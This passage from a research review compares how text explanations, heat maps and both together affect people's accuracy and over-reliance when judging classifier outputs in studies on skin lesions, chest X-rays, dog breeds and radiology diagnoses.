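People also rated each version for trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness, but only usefulness rose significantly with the hybrid. However, the journal version, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), reports significant increases in all five for a study with the same number of participants. Because the two accounts conflict, these ratings are weaker evidence than the stated preferences. Neither preferences nor ratings measure understanding, and Szymanski and colleagues note that lay users can misunderstand a system without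 realising it.

The effect of the hybrid also depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys activities that require thought. The researchers split people at the median and compared each group's 0-to-100 ratings of the hybrid and the single form.

| Change in rating with the hybrid | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 |
| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 |
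| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 |

All three differences between the groups were narrowly significant (p = 0.024 to 0.039). People who enjoy thinking rated the hybrid slightly below the single form, although they might be expected to welcome more information. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that these people look for extra explanation mainly when they disagree with a recommendation, and most participants agreed with theirs. Both groups still preferred the hybrid overall. The researchers propose showing one form by default and the other on request.

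The averages in this table also fit poorly with the claim that the hybrid was more useful. They show a small gain in one half of the sample and a larger loss in the other, which should not produce a clear overall gain, although the table leaves out people who scored exactly at the median.

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, compared separate groups given text, charts or both, which neither of the two studies by Szymanski and colleagues did. The 375 participants rated the credibility of online statements from 1 to 100, and a rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale.

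The text gave an AI system's verdict on a statement, the probability that the statement was true, how many articles supported or opposed it, and how reliable the sources were. The charts showed the same numbers without the verdict in words. People rated 34.1% of the statements correctly without help from the AI, 38.6% with charts, 47.2% with text and 49.6% with both. Accuracy with both did not differ significantly from accuracy with text alone.

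Two other groups heard the text instead of reading it, which should have made it easier to combine with the charts. The group that only heard the text did well, scoring 55.6%, but the group that also saw charts scored about the same, at 55.3%.

These scores measure agreement with the AI more than understanding of it. The AI was always right in this experiment and the text stated its conclusion, so anyone who followed the text scored well. Accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first statement to 63.2% on the fourth as people's ratings moved towards the AI's. The study is still informative about the form of explanations, because people followed the charts less than the text even though both contained the same probabilities.

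### The combination or the words?

Whether showing both helps depends on the comparison group. The table below shows how much better the combined explanation did than each form alone, in the studies that tested both. A minus sign means it did worse.

| Study | Lead over the visual form alone | Lead over the words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nahulanthran and colleagues, facial expressions | Significant | Not significant |
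| Plummer and colleagues, fashion | 13.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Plummer and colleagues, animals | −1.3 points | −8.8 points |
| Robbemond and colleagues, printed text | 11.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Robbemond and colleagues, spoken text | 16.7 points | −0.3 points |

In these studies, most of the gain from showing both comes from the text. People who have only a heat map or a chart usually do better when they also get a good explanatory sentence, but no study shows a significant benefit from adding a visual explanation to the same sentence. The reconstructed facial-expression scores don't rule out a moderate benefit, and the results for the animal pictures don't rule out harm.

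Visuals may have had a weak effect partly because the text already gave the location. People who read "nose wrinkled" and can see the photograph know where to look, since a face has one nose, so the outline repeats what they know. A heat map should add more when the text leaves the location open. If a photograph shows two blackbirds and the text mentions "a red shoulder patch", only the map can show which bird the classifier used. The same is true of a skin photograph with several irregular moles.

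A direct test with four groups could check this by including some photographs in which the words identify a single place and some in which they could refer to several. If the map supplies information missing from the words, people shown both should outperform people shown only the words mainly on the ambiguous photographs. If they outperform them by the same amount on both kinds, the map may simply be making people look more carefully.

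Such a study would have to be larger than most so far. It would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between words alone and both together. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but could still matter in a widely used system, it would need about 390 per group.

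## Does showing both help people notice the classifier's mistakes?

In the forward-simulation studies, most of the gain from showing both forms came from the text. But a sentence that makes a classifier easier to predict can also make its wrong labels easier to believe, as it did for lay people judging photographs of skin. An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that adding a heat map to the sentence undoes some of that harm. However, an experiment with photographs of dogs found that people accepted more wrong labels with a heat map and text than with a heat map alone.

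### Eighty X-rays and four kinds of help

Kayser and colleagues tested all four conditions needed to separate the effects of the two forms: no explanation, a heat map, text, and both. Their participants were 85 doctors and medical students, not lay people, and they screened applicants with a short quiz on three X-rays. Some participants were training to become radiologists, but none had yet qualified as one. They wanted people who knew enough not to depend entirely on the AI but might still benefit from its help.

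Each person judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each condition, with the conditions in random order. Every X-ray came with background on the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers told them that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one would not affect how they treated the next. In fact, the same classifier made all the suggestions, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that it was right 70% of the time.

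The heat maps came from Grad-CAM. The text came from a generator that received the classifier's image features and label. It had learned to write from explanations in radiologists' reports, so, like the bird-sentence generator, it could give reasons that the classifier didn't use. It also learned to express doubt as radiologists do, so some of its sentences were tentative.

### When good explanations come with wrong advice

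Three experienced radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated how factually correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the explanation with the X-ray, not with the classifier's calculations, so these ratings don't measure faithfulness.

A correct explanation can come with wrong advice, as with the bird sentences that Morrison and colleagues tested. Kayser and colleagues therefore sorted the cases by whether the advice was right and by whether the explanation's rating fell in the upper or lower half. The table uses their examples.

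| | Explanation in the more correct half | Explanation in the less correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Convincing: the AI correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well. Accuracy was high, especially with text. | Confusing: the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled food or liquid) but explained it badly. People did worse than with no explanation. |
| Advice wrong | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs and gave a good explanation. People tended to agree with it. | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung and gave a poor explanation. The poor explanation helped people notice the mistake. |

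The quality of the explanation correctly indicates whether the advice is right in convincing and revealing cases, but suggests the opposite in confusing and misleading ones. Participants couldn't tell which kind of case they were looking at without already knowing the correct answer.

### Text alone did worst on wrong advice

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people who saw only text scored 7.3 percentage points lower than people who saw both forms, and 6.2 points lower than people who saw only a heat map (p < 0.05 for each). Each person saw about six wrong suggestions per condition, so the larger gap is a little under half a mistake per person.

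Subtracting one gap from the other shows that people with both forms scored only about one point higher than people with heat maps alone, so adding text to a heat map made almost no difference. Adding a heat map to text made a clear difference.

Text alone also made people more likely to agree with suggestions, from an average of 63.8% in the other conditions to 67.3%. This helped in confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor. People with text alone scored 6.6 points higher in these cases than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both. In misleading cases, however, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

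In the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, Kayser (2025) writes that clinicians' over-reliance on textual explanations led to more diagnostic errors. This was true when the advice was wrong, but textual explanations did not significantly lower accuracy overall.

### The benefit of both depended on the explanation's quality

The combined explanation did best in the convincing and revealing cases taken together, where the explanation's quality matched that of the advice. The researchers' statistical model estimated accuracy in these cases at 76.5% with text alone, and the other figures can be calculated from the differences they report.

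| Shown with the suggestion | Accuracy when explanation and advice were both right or both wrong |
|---|---|
| Text | 76.5% |
| Nothing more | 77.3% |
| Heat map | 79.1% |
| Heat map and text | 83.6% |

The combined explanation scored 6.3 points higher than no explanation, 7.1 points higher than text alone and 4.5 points higher than heat maps alone. Elsewhere, the paper gives the lead over no explanation as 4.3 points, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. Combining text and heat maps improved on no explanation by more than the sum of their separate effects, since text alone did slightly worse than no explanation and heat maps alone did only slightly better.

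The pattern reversed when the explanation and the advice did not match. Heat maps then lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation (p < 0.05), and heat maps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Accuracy did not drop like this with text alone.

Whether a combined explanation is worth showing therefore depends on how often its quality matches the advice. If s is the share of cases in which it does, the average effect compared with no explanation is:

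change = s × 6.3 − (1 − s) × 3.9

This is positive when s is above about 38%, or about 48% if the smaller figure of 4.3 points is right. The researchers selected X-rays to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so the mix in their experiment isn't good evidence of what a hospital would see. Still, the calculation suggests that an explanation generator can become less useful as it improves, because if it learns to write equally good explanations for right and wrong labels, the revealing cases become misleading.

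### Did people check the map against the text?

Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined information from the map and the text to work out whether the AI was right. Another possibility is that the heat map made people suspicious, which would help them catch more mistakes without improving their understanding. Participants thought the AI with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were the same classifier.

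General suspicion can't easily explain the 7.1-point lead over text, though. The advice was wrong for 24 of the 80 X-rays and right for 56. If half of the explanations count as good and half as poor, there must be 16 more convincing cases (right advice with a good explanation) than revealing ones (wrong advice with a poor explanation). For example, if 18 of the wrong suggestions had poor explanations, 34 of the right ones would have good explanations. People who rejected more advice of every kind would lose more in the convincing cases than they gained in the revealing ones, but people who saw both forms did better over the two kinds of case together. They seem to have responded more to the quality of the explanation than people who saw only text did.

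It is less clear how participants did this. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The text took time to read, but including the map as well added only 0.3 seconds, which was not a significant increase. That left little time to compare each phrase carefully with the map. Trained readers may have needed only a glance, because they can quickly see when a map is bright over the wrong part of the chest.

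The usefulness ratings fit this account. After each X-ray, participants rated how much the explanation had helped them decide. When they had correctly rejected the advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, since an obviously bad map can warn people that the advice is wrong. Ratings of text alone, or of text and heat map together, didn't follow this pattern. The ratings therefore support the idea that heat maps helped people notice mistakes, but they don't show that people compared the map with the text.

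### How secure are these results?

The researchers registered their plan before the experiment and used pilot studies to choose the number of participants. They still made many comparisons, and some of those will look significant by chance. In an appendix, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a stricter threshold:

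threshold for the k-th smallest of m p-values = 0.05 × k / m

A result with p = 0.04 can remain significant after the correction only if at least 80% of the tests gave p-values below 0.05, while for a result with p = 0.004, 8% is enough. Kayser and colleagues report that some effects were no longer significant after the correction, but that combined explanations still gave a significant boost when their quality matched that of the advice.

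The most secure of the main results are the leads over no explanation and over text in the matching cases, which had p-values below 0.005. The worse results with text on wrong advice and the 4.5-point lead of both forms over heat maps are less secure, because the paper reports them only as p < 0.05. The evidence against showing text alone is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

The matching cases also differ somewhat between conditions, because the radiologists rated the heat map, the text and the combination separately. One X-ray could count as a matching case for the map and a mismatched one for the text. The statistical model accounts for some X-rays being harder than others, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The researchers also left out X-rays on which one radiologist answered "not present" and another "definitely present". Such cases are common in practice,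 and a doctor might rely more on an explanation when the image is ambiguous.

### What the participants preferred

At the end, participants ranked the four versions of the AI. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text and heat maps together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps alone (3.11). Slightly more people ranked the combination first (40.0%) than text alone (38.9%), but more people also ranked it third or last. Text alone scored highest on all five qualities in the survey, including trust and how easy the explanations were to understand.

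A hospital that chose by average rank would pick the version that did worst on wrong advice.

### Dog breeds with a story attached

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) added text to heat maps. Participants judged the breed labels that a classifier gave to photographs of dogs. Each participant saw some labels with only a Grad-CAM heat map and others with the map and a narrative written by GPT-4o. Both conditions included right and wrong labels.

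The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. People who read a narrative were also more likely to accept wrong labels, which the researchers describe as a risk of overtrust. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how serious the harm was.

The increase in confidence is less worrying than the increase in wrong labels people accepted. If people become more confident mainly when the classifier is right, their confidence may be a better guide to whether their answer is correct. Accepting more wrong labels has no such benefit, and since overall accuracy didn't improve, any gain from accepting more right labels at best offset the extra mistakes.

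The experiment had no text-only condition, so it can't show whether people would have accepted even more wrong labels if they had seen the narratives without the heat map.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments seem to conflict less given that each added a different form of explanation. The main finding of Kayser and colleagues is about adding a heat map to text, while Naiseh and colleagues tested adding text to a heat map. If text encourages people to agree with the classifier and a map makes them more careful, showing both could be safer than text alone but riskier than a map alone.

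| | Chest X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Generator trained on radiologists' reports | GPT-4o |
| Adding a heat map to text, when the classifier was wrong | Accuracy rose by 7.3 points | Not tested |
| Adding text to a heat map, when the classifier was wrong | Accuracy rose by about 1 point | People accepted more wrong labels |
| Effect on accuracy overall | No significant difference | No improvement |

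This explanation is incomplete, because the X-ray experiment also allows the second comparison, and adding text to a heat map did no visible harm there. But that result is imprecise. A gap of 6.2 points on wrong advice was statistically significant, which implies a margin of error of up to about six points for similar comparisons. The true effect of adding text could therefore be anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of about seven, a range that includes a moderate harm like the one Naiseh and colleagues may have found.

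If the difference is real, the four-way scheme could explain it. A combined explanation helps people catch a mistake when it looks worse for a wrong label than for a right one. For the X-rays it usually did, since the radiologists rated explanations for wrong advice much lower. With dogs, the map and the text may each look as good for a wrong label as for a right one.

The finding for the map matches the earlier results on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the classifier mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, a similar sled dog, Grad-CAM often highlighted the whole face, which gave people no reason to doubt the predicted breed.

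The text could have the same problem. If GPT-4o was asked to justify the wrong breed, it could mention a thick coat, pointed ears and a curled tail, which both the Eskimo dog and the malamute have. The X-ray text came from a smaller, specialised model that often made factual errors when the label was wrong. A trained reader could notice those errors, so the weaker generator gave people a better warning that the classifier was wrong.

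Participants' knowledge may also matter. Someone trained to read chest X-rays can notice when a map highlights a healthy part of the lung. But most people can't tell an Eskimo dog from a malamute, so even a false statement about the breed might not alert them to a mistake. The lay people who judged skin lesions had the same difficulty with vague descriptions of moles.

The results fit all of these explanations but can't distinguish between them, because the two experiments differed in subject, text generator and participants. To test the role of explanation quality, researchers could ask dog experts to rate the maps and narratives, as the radiologists did. If the wrong labels came mostly with good explanations, the dog experiment would be a test of misleading cases, and its result would agree with that of the X-ray experiment. To test the role of knowledge, researchers could give the same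 X-rays and explanations to lay people.

### Can a different kind of text expose mistakes?

These comparisons group all text together, although a sentence, a list of alternatives and a long argument might affect people differently. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared formats among 101 radiologists in the United States. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so the results are of limited use for predicting what non-experts would do.

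Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, without a heat map, in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (p = 0.001). The brief answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this.

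| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with the argument than with the list, but no less often than with the brief answer. Part of the argument's advantage over the brief answer arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. Among patients for whom GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the researchers found no significant benefit from the argument. But that analysis left out many cases, and the argument still had an advantage in a different analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right (p = 0.016).

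The result for the list suggests that alternatives don't necessarily make people more critical. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians can mistake five named options for a complete set and stop considering anything else. However, GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in each format, with only four wrong diagnoses out of 20 for the argument and seven for the list. Some of the gap may be due to how convincing those particular mistakes were.

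More text does not always increase over-reliance. Specialists were no more likely to follow wrong step-by-step arguments than wrong brief answers, even though the arguments averaged 189 words, about three times as long. Nobody has yet tested whether adding a heat map would help specialists or non-experts find the faulty step in such an argument.

### The cost of being suspicious

People can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. The AI was right 80% of the time. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice.

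In one condition, the AI also marked its evidence on the scan. When advice with these markings was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. Yesil presents this as a sign that the markings helped clinicians recognise correct advice. But the comparison is with no AI, so correct advice without markings might have helped just as much.

As with the text about skin lesions, the effect on average accuracy depends on how often the classifier is right. At the 70% accuracy of the X-ray experiment, a loss of 3.1 points on right advice would cancel the 7.3 points that people gained on wrong advice by seeing a heat map with the text. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a loss of 0.8 points would be enough. A heat map can therefore help people catch mistakes without making their decisions more accurate on average, if it also makes them reject a few more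 correct labels.
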